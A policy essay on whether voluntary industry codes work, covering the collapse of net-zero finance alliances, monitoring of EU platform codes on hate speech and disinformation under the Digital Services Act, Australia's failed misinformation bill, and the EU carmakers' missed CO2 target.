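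A rule that GFANZ's leaders had praised in June had therefore lost its force by the end of October, more than seven months before existing members would have had to obey it. Race to Zero's supporters disputed that the campaign had retreated. Scott reports in *NGOs raise fears of backtracking as fossil fuel phase-out language softened* that Nigel Topping, one of the UN officials who led the campaign, argued that the science-based targets members had to set already ruled out new coal. Thomas Hale, co-chair of the expert group that reviewed members, said the new wording kept the substance while making it "ironclad" against legal threats. They may be right about the logic, but removing the phrase "no new coal projects" still loosened the rule, because outsiders can easily check whether a bank is complying with that phrase, whereas a bank can argue for years about which scientific scenario to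 follow.

Campaigners saw this as surrender. Euronews (2022) quoted Paddy McCully of Reclaim Finance, who said GFANZ was "giving in to their Wall Street members". Clifford Rossi, a former bank risk officer, gave a more sympathetic account in American Banker's *Pushback from U.S. banks softens GFANZ climate rules*. He thought GFANZ had been overly aggressive and then faced strong complaints from bankers who had not expected such harsh restrictions.

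### How the alliances ended

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance was the first to break up. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 American state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members to question whether their cooperation was legal, and many of the largest insurers resigned within weeks. In April 2024 the UN Environment Programme closed the alliance and started a discussion forum that does not require insurers to set targets.

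The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members had to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050, though the alliance never adopted a firm rule against financing new fossil-fuel projects. The six largest American banks left within about two months of Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Canadian banks followed, and then some large banks elsewhere.

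In April 2025 the alliance loosened its rules to keep its remaining members. It no longer required them to align with 1.5°C, and its new guidance gave them more flexibility over their climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). Members kept leaving, and in August the alliance paused its work and asked those that remained to vote on ending membership and only providing guidance. They agreed, and it closed on 3 October 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). Its guidance is still available to any bank.

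Two of these three alliances have closed, and the third, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, survived by asking less of its members. According to ESG Dive, it suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. That October it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025)). It said the change reflected "jurisdictional realities" and would suit firms from a wider range of markets.

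### Antitrust law and politics

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. Each large bank can legally decide on its own that coal is a bad investment, but if the banks agree to stop lending to coal companies, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. In an interview with Jessop of Reuters, Carney gave this legal risk as the reason for dropping the link with Race to Zero, and GFANZ emphasised that its members would decide "unilaterally" which of its recommendations to follow.

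The legal risk was real, but the pressure was also political. In the summer of 2022, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to BlackRock that its fossil fuel policies violated antitrust law and threatened national security. In October, 19 state attorneys general announced that they were investigating whether six banks' climate commitments could harm the states' economies. Officials in oil- and coal-producing states wanted to protect local industries. Hale called for reform, arguing that opponents of climate policy had "weaponized" competition law.

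It is unclear how much of the retreat the law itself caused. Race to Zero had taken legal advice and changed its wording before GFANZ cut the link, so Energy Monitor found it unclear why GFANZ still needed to. The largest wave of exits came two years later, when the antitrust statutes were the same but more likely to be used. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock and two other asset managers, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal, and the incoming administration strongly favoured fossil fuels.

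A bank sets its own climate target without any agreement with its rivals, so fear of an antitrust suit would be a reason to leave an alliance but not to abandon the target. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that five of the six largest American banks kept their targets after they left. The sixth, Wells Fargo, dropped its 2050 goal and its interim 2030 goals. Antitrust risk explains the behaviour of the five reasonably well, but Wells Fargo must have had further reasons. The Sierra Club considers these internal targets far more important than alliance membership, though its review found that they fell short of global climate goals.

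In the models of voluntary codes, companies act because they fear a law that would force them to do more. With net-zero pledges, companies instead risked legal trouble for doing too much together. A government could reduce this risk by making the requirements compulsory, since a bank that obeys a regulation is not conspiring with its competitors. When the banking alliance closed, some observers called on regulators to fill the gap, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap*.

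### Did companies with approved targets cut emissions?

Pledges may have achieved something despite the failure of the alliances. Companies with SBTi-approved targets cut their emissions by 25% between 2015 and 2020, according to the United Nations (2021). They did much better than the rest of the world, but cleaner and better-run companies may have been more likely to join.

Kaspereit's review of 20 studies shows that the estimated effect of climate targets depends heavily on how companies are compared. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies reduced their emissions after making a commitment, but the effect was small, and the companies that committed tended to have lower emissions to begin with. Gehrke and colleagues estimated the benefit of an approved target at 4% to 15%. When Berg and colleagues accounted for whether a company had hired an outside firm to check its emissions data,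 they found no evidence that SBTi targets reduced emissions, while companies with outside checks cut their carbon intensity by 3.3%. Perhaps careful companies tend both to set targets and to have their data checked, and the reductions found in the earlier studies came from that care rather than from the targets. If outside checks have an effect of their own, SBTi's decision to require them from larger companies is more promising than the rest of version 2.0.

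The old practice of silently removing companies from SBTi's list adds a further bias. A researcher who compares the companies still listed with everyone else unknowingly leaves out many that committed and gave up, which makes the average result look better than it should.

The evidence is stronger that SBTi changed the targets themselves. Freiberg and colleagues compared targets set by the same company and found that they became more difficult when the company adopted SBTi's method. The company also invested more in cutting carbon. This makes it less likely that companies were just relabeling old plans. Committed banks may also have influenced their customers. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that high-emission companies that had borrowed from these banks later received less credit.

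Some voluntary practices have also become law. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard that SBTi uses, increasingly underlies compulsory climate reporting, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. The European Union requires many large companies to report their emissions and describe any transition plan they have, although it recently exempted many of the companies it first meant to cover. These laws make reporting compulsory but generally leave companies free to choose their targets, or to have none, so the promise to cut emissions has remained voluntary so far.

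### How exits limit a rule

A hypothetical alliance of ten banks shows how the freedom to leave can prevent rules from tightening even when most members would accept stricter ones. Each member gains one point for every bank in the alliance, itself included, because a large group impresses customers and gives critics no single target. The least willing bank loses 9.5 points by following the rules, the next loses 8.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the most willing. With ten members, each bank gains 10 points, which is more than any of them loses, so everyone stays.

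Suppose the alliance now adopts a stricter rule that raises each bank's cost by one point. The least willing bank leaves because its cost would be 10.5 and its benefit only 10. That reduces the benefit to 9 for the others, so the next bank, whose cost is 9.5, leaves too. The exits continue in this way until no banks are left. Nine of the ten banks would have stayed under the stricter rule if the first had not left, but the alliance cannot adopt the rule without collapsing. If the costs were less evenly spaced, the exits would stop partway.

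An investigation by state officials that makes membership one point worse for each member has the same effect as the stricter rule. The alliance can win back members who object to a rule by relaxing it, but a weaker rule doesn't help if they object to the legal and political risk of belonging. This is probably why the banking alliance's concessions in April 2025 failed to stop the exits.

An alliance could avoid this trap by accepting that it will be small. GFANZ had made that difficult. At the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, it presented its size, more than $130 trillion of capital, as its main achievement, so losing JPMorgan would have been a public defeat. In 2022, the GFANZ group with the strictest rules on fossil fuels was the one for asset owners, such as pension funds. They invest their own money and have fewer clients to lose, which may have made strict rules easier to accept.

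SBTi raised its minimum standard twice while companies were free to leave, but the cuts they were promising then lay years ahead. Companies could be praised for a tougher target long before they had to pay for it. Once the 2030 targets were close enough to cost money, SBTi made the net-zero target optional and said that best efforts were enough. It may have learned from experience that its earlier rules were unrealistic, as Starace suggests, or feared losing the companies that could not comply. The first full assessments under version 2.0 are due in about 2032, and a company that expects a bad result can leave before then.

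## Public monitoring in Europe's codes for online platforms

A bank could escape a net-zero alliance's rules by leaving, but an online platform that leaves a European code must still obey European law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also propose more laws. The Commission sponsored a code on illegal hate speech in 2016 and another on disinformation in 2018. Outside groups have checked how well companies follow both codes, and the results for each named company are public. In 2025 the Commission brought both codes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how platforms must handle illegal and harmful content.

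### Testing the hate speech code

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the hate speech code with the Commission in May 2016. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and LinkedIn were among those that joined later (Pingen, 2021, *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*). The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours.

The test resembles mystery shopping. For about six weeks, partner organisations, most of them civil society groups, look for posts they consider illegal under national law and report them. They record how quickly the company reviews each report, whether it removes the post and whether it replies. In spring 2022, 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634 reports. About three quarters went through the tools open to any user, and the rest through special channels for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose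 reports a platform treats as more reliable.

The table takes its figures from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed by Facebook | Removed by YouTube | Removed by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Facebook 50%, YouTube 61% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| May 2017 | Facebook 58%, YouTube 43% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
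| January 2018 | Facebook 89%, YouTube 63% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | Facebook 93%, YouTube 84% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | All companies 90% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | All companies 81% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| November 2022 | All companies 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

Facebook and YouTube improved a great deal in the first four years, and Twitter improved less. Reviews then slowed, and the share of reported posts that companies removed fell from 71% in 2020 to 64% in 2022. TikTok was the only company to review reports faster in 2022 than in 2021.

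Every company still met the code's target in 2022, because the code required them only to review a majority of reports within 24 hours. Companies had been far above that level for years, and nobody had raised the target as their performance improved and then got worse.

The improvement can't be credited to the code alone. In 2017 Germany passed a law that generally gave platforms 24 hours to deal with clearly illegal posts and threatened fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Facebook's biggest gain in speed came that year. The later decline coincided with the making of the DSA, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 and which entered into force in November 2022. In the models of voluntary codes, a company has less reason to make an effort once the law it hoped to prevent is certain to pass. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits neglect or a set of posts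 that were harder to judge. Whatever the cause, publishing each company's results every year was not enough to stop the decline.

The Commission eventually tightened the target. According to Agence Europe, the revised code it recognised under the DSA in January 2025 requires platforms to review at least two-thirds of reports within 24 hours. The first results followed in April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* records that 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 reports. Companies reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the posts.

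The overall average is below the new target and lower than in any of the previous three rounds. But Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* says that most platforms met their commitments and that a significant share of the reported cases was disputed or otherwise in question. The average therefore doesn't show which companies fell short, but it does suggest that a stricter target has not yet brought faster reviews.

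### What the removal figures measure

The test measures how companies handle posts that the partner groups find and report, not how much hate speech people see. The Commission says the figures are not meant to be statistically representative.

Even the trend is less certain than it looks, partly because the average depends on how many reports each company receives. In 2022, Facebook and Twitter received almost three quarters of them. If the five main platforms had counted equally, the share of reports reviewed within 24 hours would have been 70% instead of 64%. YouTube's removal rate rose from 59% to 90% in a year, but YouTube received only 423 reports in 2022, so some of the increase may come from which posts the groups happened to find.

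Companies also treat some reporters better than others. In 2022 they removed content reported by trusted flaggers at a rate 25 percentage points higher than content reported through the ordinary tools, up from a gap of 13.5 points a year earlier. Trusted flaggers often used their special channel to report posts that the same company had already left online after an ordinary report, so the gap is unlikely to be due to easier cases. An ordinary user should expect a lower removal rate than the average.

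More recent figures are consistent with this. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* reported that platforms had removed about 19% of the antisemitic posts that users flagged and about 18% of those that nobody flagged. Flagging therefore appears to have made almost no difference. Some of these posts may have been legal, though, so these rates are only loosely comparable with the Commission's 60.6%.

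A high removal rate isn't always good, either. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the partner groups on 15.5% of the posts they reported, because it thought those posts broke neither its own rules nor the law. It didn't remove about 31% of the reported posts, so honest disagreement might account for half of those left online. A company that deleted everything the groups reported would score 100% however many of the posts were lawful, because the test doesn't count posts that companies should have left alone.

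Some of the groups that run the test have also criticised it. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, surveyed them in 2019 and 2022 and carried out more than twenty interviews. At first the groups only collected data for the Commission. Over time they began to question the exercise openly, gathered evidence for their criticisms and won a larger part in running it. This is some protection against the lenient monitors that Sabel and colleagues worried about, since these groups had no reason to flatter the companies.

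### The disinformation code gets indicators

Disinformation is a harder subject for a code because most of it is legal. The 2018 code asked companies to take steps such as cutting off advertising money for people who spread falsehoods, labelling political advertisements and supporting researchers. Companies reported on their own progress in whatever form they liked.

In a September 2020 assessment, the Commission found that the code had made platforms' policies more visible, but that companies applied it inconsistently across services and countries. The code lacked shared definitions and common indicators, and outsiders had too little data to check what the companies said.

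The 2022 version addressed much of this criticism. It has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and for most measures a company must answer specific questions in its reports, some with a description and others with a number. One question, for example, is how many researchers applied for a platform's data and how many the platform accepted. The largest platforms report every six months. The written requirements were clearly stricter than before, though each company could still choose which measures to sign.

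The first reports, in early 2023, were poor. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, call their study of these reports the first comprehensive check on the platforms that had signed. Nine academics also analysed the reports, according to The Journal, and judged 55% of the answers to descriptive questions and 64% of the answers to numerical ones missing or incomplete. Only the chapter on political advertising earned a grade of "adequate". The indicators were still useful, because missing answers to precise questions are easy to count. Under the 2018 code, a company could have listed its good work instead of answering such questions.

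Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, left the disinformation code in 2023. It lost neither customers nor a licence by leaving, and the other large platforms stayed.

### What recognition under the Digital Services Act changes

In February 2025, the Commission recognised the disinformation code as a "code of conduct" under the DSA, at the signatories' request and with effect from 1 July. The code remains voluntary, but a company's decision whether to sign it now matters under the DSA.

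The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services pose to society and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It doesn't specify which steps against disinformation are reasonable, but the Commission can now use the code as a benchmark. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that a platform may refuse to take part, but that refusing without a good reason can count against it when the Commission decides whether it has broken the law. A platform that rejects a measure should be able to show that its alternative works at least as well.

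However, the Commission warned that taking part in the hate speech code "does not in itself presume compliance with the DSA", according to Agence Europe.

Recognition also means that an independent auditor must check every year whether a very large platform has kept the commitments it signed. If the auditor finds a failure, the company has a month to respond to the recommendations and report to the Commission on what it has done. This is much stricter than self-reporting. The disinformation code took about seven years to make outside audits compulsory, compared with sixteen for the chemical industry.

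This partly converts the voluntary commitments into law. Platforms have a legal duty to reduce risks and to accept an audit, but each still decides which commitments the auditor will examine. A company that expects to fail an audit on some measure can withdraw its signature from that measure beforehand. The EU gives its code of practice for general-purpose AI a comparable role under a different law.

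### Commitments dropped before the audits

In January 2025, shortly before the Code of Practice on Disinformation was recognised under the Digital Services Act, the Commission published new lists of the measures each service had agreed to follow. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compared these lists with those from 2022 for 11 services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Each measure counts once for every service that signed it.

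| Part of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising in general | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency website | 154 | 139 | −10% |
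| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Democracy Reporting International campaigns for the code and has signed it, but its count is based on the companies' own documents. Its later paper gives slightly different numbers for some services but the same overall fall of about 31%.

The total understates the loss because it includes three parts of the code (monitoring, the website and the task force) that deal with running the code itself. Excluding those parts, the number of commitments fell by 44%, from 490 to 273. By 2025, the three parts made up more than half of what the companies had signed.

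Microsoft's services cut the most, each by about half. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, dropped all 11 of its fact-checking measures, saying they were out of proportion to its risks. Yet in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated election misinformation and related dangers as a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. For some other measures, it cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. This reason is more revealing, because a company can accept a vague commitment for years if nobody audits it. LinkedIn may have had a fair point about the wording, but Democracy Reporting International notes that the code's indicators make its commitments easier to audit than most of the DSA's general duties.

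Google Search and YouTube also withdrew from all the fact-checking measures, which Google said were not a relevant or practicable way for them to reduce disinformation. Google and TikTok withdrew from the measures on political advertising, saying they did not allow it. But a ban still has to be enforced, and politicians had got around TikTok's during the Romanian elections. TikTok still offered to keep publishing some figures on its enforcement.

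On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Two weeks later, Facebook and Instagram had kept nearly all their European fact-checking measures, though Meta said it would keep them under review. TikTok kept some of its own measures on condition that similar services did the same, so a withdrawal by Meta could free TikTok to drop them. This is close to the conditional pledge that Han and colleagues modelled.

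The approaching audits were probably not the only cause of the retreat. The new American administration was hostile to European regulation of American platforms, and fact-checking had become a political target in the United States. Platforms did not retreat in a similar way from the hate speech code, although it also brought audits, and Agence Europe found it paradoxical that they had sought that code's recognition themselves. One difference is that the law already required platforms to deal with illegal posts, so signing the hate speech code committed them to little new.

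The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of fact-checking organisations, argued in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. It found that Google and YouTube had answered "not subscribed" to questions about fact-checking in their reports on late 2024, when they were still signed up to most of the measures. The written code loosened a great deal in January 2025, but companies' behaviour may have changed much less.

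### Compliance after recognition

The newest evidence on fact-checking is *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), which compares the platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. Botan rated Meta, Google and TikTok as partly compliant on working with fact-checkers and on using their work, and Microsoft as low on both. Only TikTok was rated above "low" on giving fact-checkers access to data.

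The fact-checkers saw things differently, mostly describing their experience with Meta and Google as good or fair and their experience with TikTok as poor. TikTok could describe its data dashboards well enough in a report, but fact-checkers said they rarely heard whether their work affected what users saw. This is a reason to survey a company's partners in an agreement as well as read the company's own reports.

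The survey, however, covers only 50 agreements, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram, four with TikTok and none with LinkedIn. Fact-checkers also have a financial interest in the answers, since platforms pay many of them. And Botan assessed commitments that Google and Microsoft had dropped by the time the code gained its new status, so her study is better evidence about the voluntary period than about the effect of audits. An earlier assessment by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers, has the same limit because it used reports from 2024. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) examined seven services against eight commitments, and Euronews reported that it found a "clear gap" between what platforms had promised and what they did.

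In March 2026, platforms published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering July to December 2025 (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026). Companies also publish yearly risk assessments and audits under the DSA towards the end of the year. These are so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press, a news site, built a tool that lets an AI assistant search them (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). Public monitoring depends on people having time to read what companies publish, and until recently only a few academics and campaigners did.

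### Enforcement without the codes

Twitter, by then called X, was still bound by the Digital Services Act (DSA) after leaving the code. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were genuine, and it also objected to X's database of advertisements and to the obstacles X put in the way of researchers who wanted public data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

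The disinformation code had chapters on the last two subjects, advertising and research. X could resign from those voluntary commitments, but it still had the legal duties. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that X is also asking an EU court to annul the fine, with the American government's support.

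Enforcement has since widened. In November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta on how Facebook and Instagram handle reports of illegal content, and made them legally binding. Users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 they now need, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to comply. The hate speech code had largely not addressed how hard it was to file a report. For years its monitors counted what companies did with the reports they received, so their figures left out users who gave up before filing one.

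The same month, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) noted that the Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, identified children's safety and addictive design as the main themes earlier in the year.

These cases rest on duties in the DSA itself. The Commission has not yet fined a platform for staying out of the disinformation code or dropping part of it, so the threat behind the benchmark is untested. If the Commission never acts on the withdrawals of January 2025, companies may reasonably conclude that they can sign as little as they like. Diplomatic pressure could make the Commission cautious. In October 2026, critics accused the EU's diplomatic service of bowing to American pressure over a conference on disinformation,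 according to Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US over disinformation* (2026).

### The free-speech objection

Critics of these codes object that officials can use them to suppress speech without passing a law. To have a post taken down, a government normally needs a statute that forbids the post and a court that can review the decision. Under a voluntary code, it can instead urge a company to remove more and hint at regulation if the company refuses. The company then deletes the post under its own rules. The person who wrote it has nobody to sue, because the government never gave an order and the company was free to delete what it liked. These critics are objecting to the threat of law, which is also what makes voluntary codes work in many other industries.

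The argument applies most strongly to the hate speech test. The Commission ranked companies by their removals, with no penalty for removing too much, so a company under pressure had a strong incentive to delete when in doubt. The argument applies less to the disinformation code, since much of it concerns advertising, labels and access to data. But the speech it covers is mostly lawful, and "reducing the risk" of disinformation can mean showing a lawful post to fewer people without telling its author.

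Democracy Reporting International replies that stronger enforcement will protect free expression by making platforms more open about what they do. Platforms already remove and demote posts on a huge scale, mostly under rules they write themselves. The DSA gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears such complaints, has judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. Platforms had left up posts they should have removed, and removed posts or blocked accounts without good reason. Meta's new commitments also allow users to explain in an appeal why a decision was wrong and to attach evidence.

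The reply is convincing about disclosure and appeals, which help the person who wrote a lawful post as much as the person who complained about it. It is weaker on removal targets. A better test would count both the lawful posts that companies took down and the unlawful ones they left up. As for official pressure, moving the codes under a statute improves on the informal arrangement of 2016, because a company can now challenge the Commission in court, as X is doing.

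### Australia's code without a law

Australia began much as the EU did, but the outcome was different. At the government's request, the technology companies' trade association, DIGI, launched a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation in February 2021, drawing on the EU's 2018 code. Companies chose which commitments to accept and published yearly reports.

The government then tried to back it with a law. A bill introduced in September 2024 would have let the media regulator demand information from platforms, approve and enforce industry codes, and set its own standards if a code failed. Opponents said this would make the state a judge of truth and push companies to remove lawful opinions. The bill passed the lower house, but the government dropped it in November because it could not win a majority in the Senate.

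The two governments faced the same objection, but the EU's broad law covered platforms' risks, illegal content and users' rights, with disinformation as one part. Australia had asked its parliament to vote on misinformation alone, which gave opponents a much clearer target. This is only one comparison, and the two parliaments differ in many other ways.

In November 2023 DIGI withdrew X's status as a signatory to the Australian code, a disciplinary step with no equivalent under the European code. A complaint had alleged that X left users without a way to report misinformation during a referendum campaign, and X had ignored the complaint process. X lost only its signatory status and continued to operate in Australia as before.

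## Whether voluntary codes hasten or delay laws

The EU built its platform codes into a law, while Australia's bill failed and left only the code. Anthropic's 2023 argument for its own policy depended on governments eventually taking over from companies, which is closer to what happened in the EU.

A voluntary code may make a law easier to write and pass. Companies learn what compliance costs, officials get measurements and a text to work from, and companies that already comply have less reason to fight a law that would also bind their competitors. But a code may also reduce the pressure for a law, because voters and campaigners think the industry is dealing with the problem. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled companies, activists and a regulator acting over time, and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.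 A single code could both delay a law and improve the one that eventually passes.

### The carmakers' promise

In 1995 the European Commission adopted a strategy for cutting carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars through voluntary commitments, information for buyers and taxes. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, signed its commitment in March 1998. According to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, its members would cut the average emissions of the new cars they sold from 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995 to 140 g by 2008, a 25% reduction, and the agreement might be extended to 120 g by 2012. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach 140 g by 2009. Members of the three associations together sold about 90% of new cars in the EU. The carmakers made these commitments to avoid legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2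 cuts* (2005).

This code was better than most because it set a numerical target and a deadline, and the Commission reported on progress every year. Its main weakness was that each association had to meet the target collectively, so a company that sold heavy cars with high fuel consumption could leave the work to a rival that sold small ones.

The table gives average emissions in grams per kilometre from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010). The last column shows what European makers' average would have been if they had cut it by the same amount every year from 1995.

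| Year | European makers | Japanese makers | Korean makers | Steady path for European makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 | 168.3 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 | 164.8 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 | 161.2 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 | 157.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 | 154.2 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 | 150.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 | 147.1 |
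| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 | 143.5 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 | 140.0 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 | – |

European makers were almost on schedule in 2000. Over the next six years they cut only 1.6 g a year, when they needed about 3.5 g, and by 2006 they had nearly stopped. They missed the 2008 target by 12.3 g, having made about three quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 g of their own target in 2009, though they had started from a higher level and the recession helped them.

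Officials knew years ahead that European carmakers would miss the 2008 CO2 target. Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* quotes an anonymous Commission source who called this common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect to say". The source's own prediction of 145–148 g/km for 2008 was still too optimistic.

### What the law took from the code

In February 2007 the Commission announced a new strategy based on legislation. The EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed on a regulation in December 2008 and adopted it in April 2009, eleven years after ACEA's promise. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that recognition of the code's failure inspired the binding targets.

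The law started from the code's measure, average grams per kilometre for new cars in an official test. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) mentions the 140 g target and progress towards it. But the regulation gave each manufacturer its own limit, based on the weight of its cars, and charged a penalty to those that exceeded it. The data collected under the code were only partly useful for this. The European Commission reported in 2010 that its existing monitoring system could not show how far each manufacturer was from its first limits.

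The law was also less ambitious than the plan it replaced. Instead of 120 g in 2012, it required an average of 130 g, which applied to 65% of each maker's new cars in 2012 and to all of them only from 2015. Tyres, air conditioning, biofuels and other measures were supposed to cut the remaining 10 g. According to the Commission, the industry as a whole had already met the 2012 step in 2009. In return for these weaker early requirements, the law also set a target of 95 g for 2020.

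Progress sped up before any of these limits applied. European makers cut 4.9 g a year between 2006 and 2009, three times their earlier pace. The approaching law probably contributed, but T&E also mentions record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2, and the Commission adds the financial crisis and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. The crisis explains 2009 better than 2008. T&E points out that car sales in 2008 were less than 7% below their ten-year average and that subsidies for new cars were not yet widespread.

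All these figures come from a laboratory test. Cars released more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap widened over the years, partly because manufacturers learned how to do well in the test. A widening gap means that the official figures overstate the improvement. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that cars released 10% more on the road than in the test in 2000, and 20% more in 2009. The official average for European makers fell by 14% over that period, but emissions on the road would have fallen by only about 6%, from 186 g to 174 g. The regulation also relied on a laboratory test, and its penalties gave manufacturers more reason to seek a good result. Turning a code into law doesn't correct a bad measure, and may give companies more reason to exploit it.

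### The car law starts to loosen

In 2023 the EU agreed that new cars must emit no CO2 from 2035, which would effectively end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025 the Commission proposed requiring a 90% cut from 2021 levels instead of 100%. Padeanu reports in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* that three of the main political groups in the European Parliament agreed in October 2026 to lower the requirement further, to 87.5%.

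The Parliament's environment committee backed that figure in November by 48 votes to 30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Carmakers could also use credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU to offset some of their emissions. For vans, the committee wanted a 35% cut by 2030, compared with 50% in the existing law and 40% in the Commission's proposal. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) called the vote a U-turn that followed heavy pressure from the car industry and governments.

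Some of the bargaining had little to do with cars. *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026) summarises German press reports that France would support weaker car rules if Germany backed French demands to favour European-made products in public subsidies and tenders. The changes were not yet law in early November, when *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026) reported that the Parliament planned another vote for December. *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (Euronews, 2026) reported that they were still moving forward on 7 December.

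So turning a code into law does not guarantee that it will only get stricter, but it does make loosening slower and easier to see. Race to Zero deleted its explicit rule on new coal after about three months. Opponents of the car law have needed a formal proposal and recorded votes to weaken it, and a year after the proposal they had still not finished. The delay also gave the law's supporters time to organise. In June seven member states urged the Commission to resist further weakening (Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026)).

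### Whether a code reduces support for a law

The carmakers' code failed in public, which helped the case for a law. A code that seems to be working could weaken that case. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They recruited voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules. Participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and then gave their views on government regulation. The policies covered six environmental issues.

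Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. This is more surprising for activists and officials, who might have been expected to recognise a token gesture. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which creates a dilemma for people who design codes. Full membership is the usual remedy for free riding and makes a code fairer, but it also removes one of the best arguments for a law.

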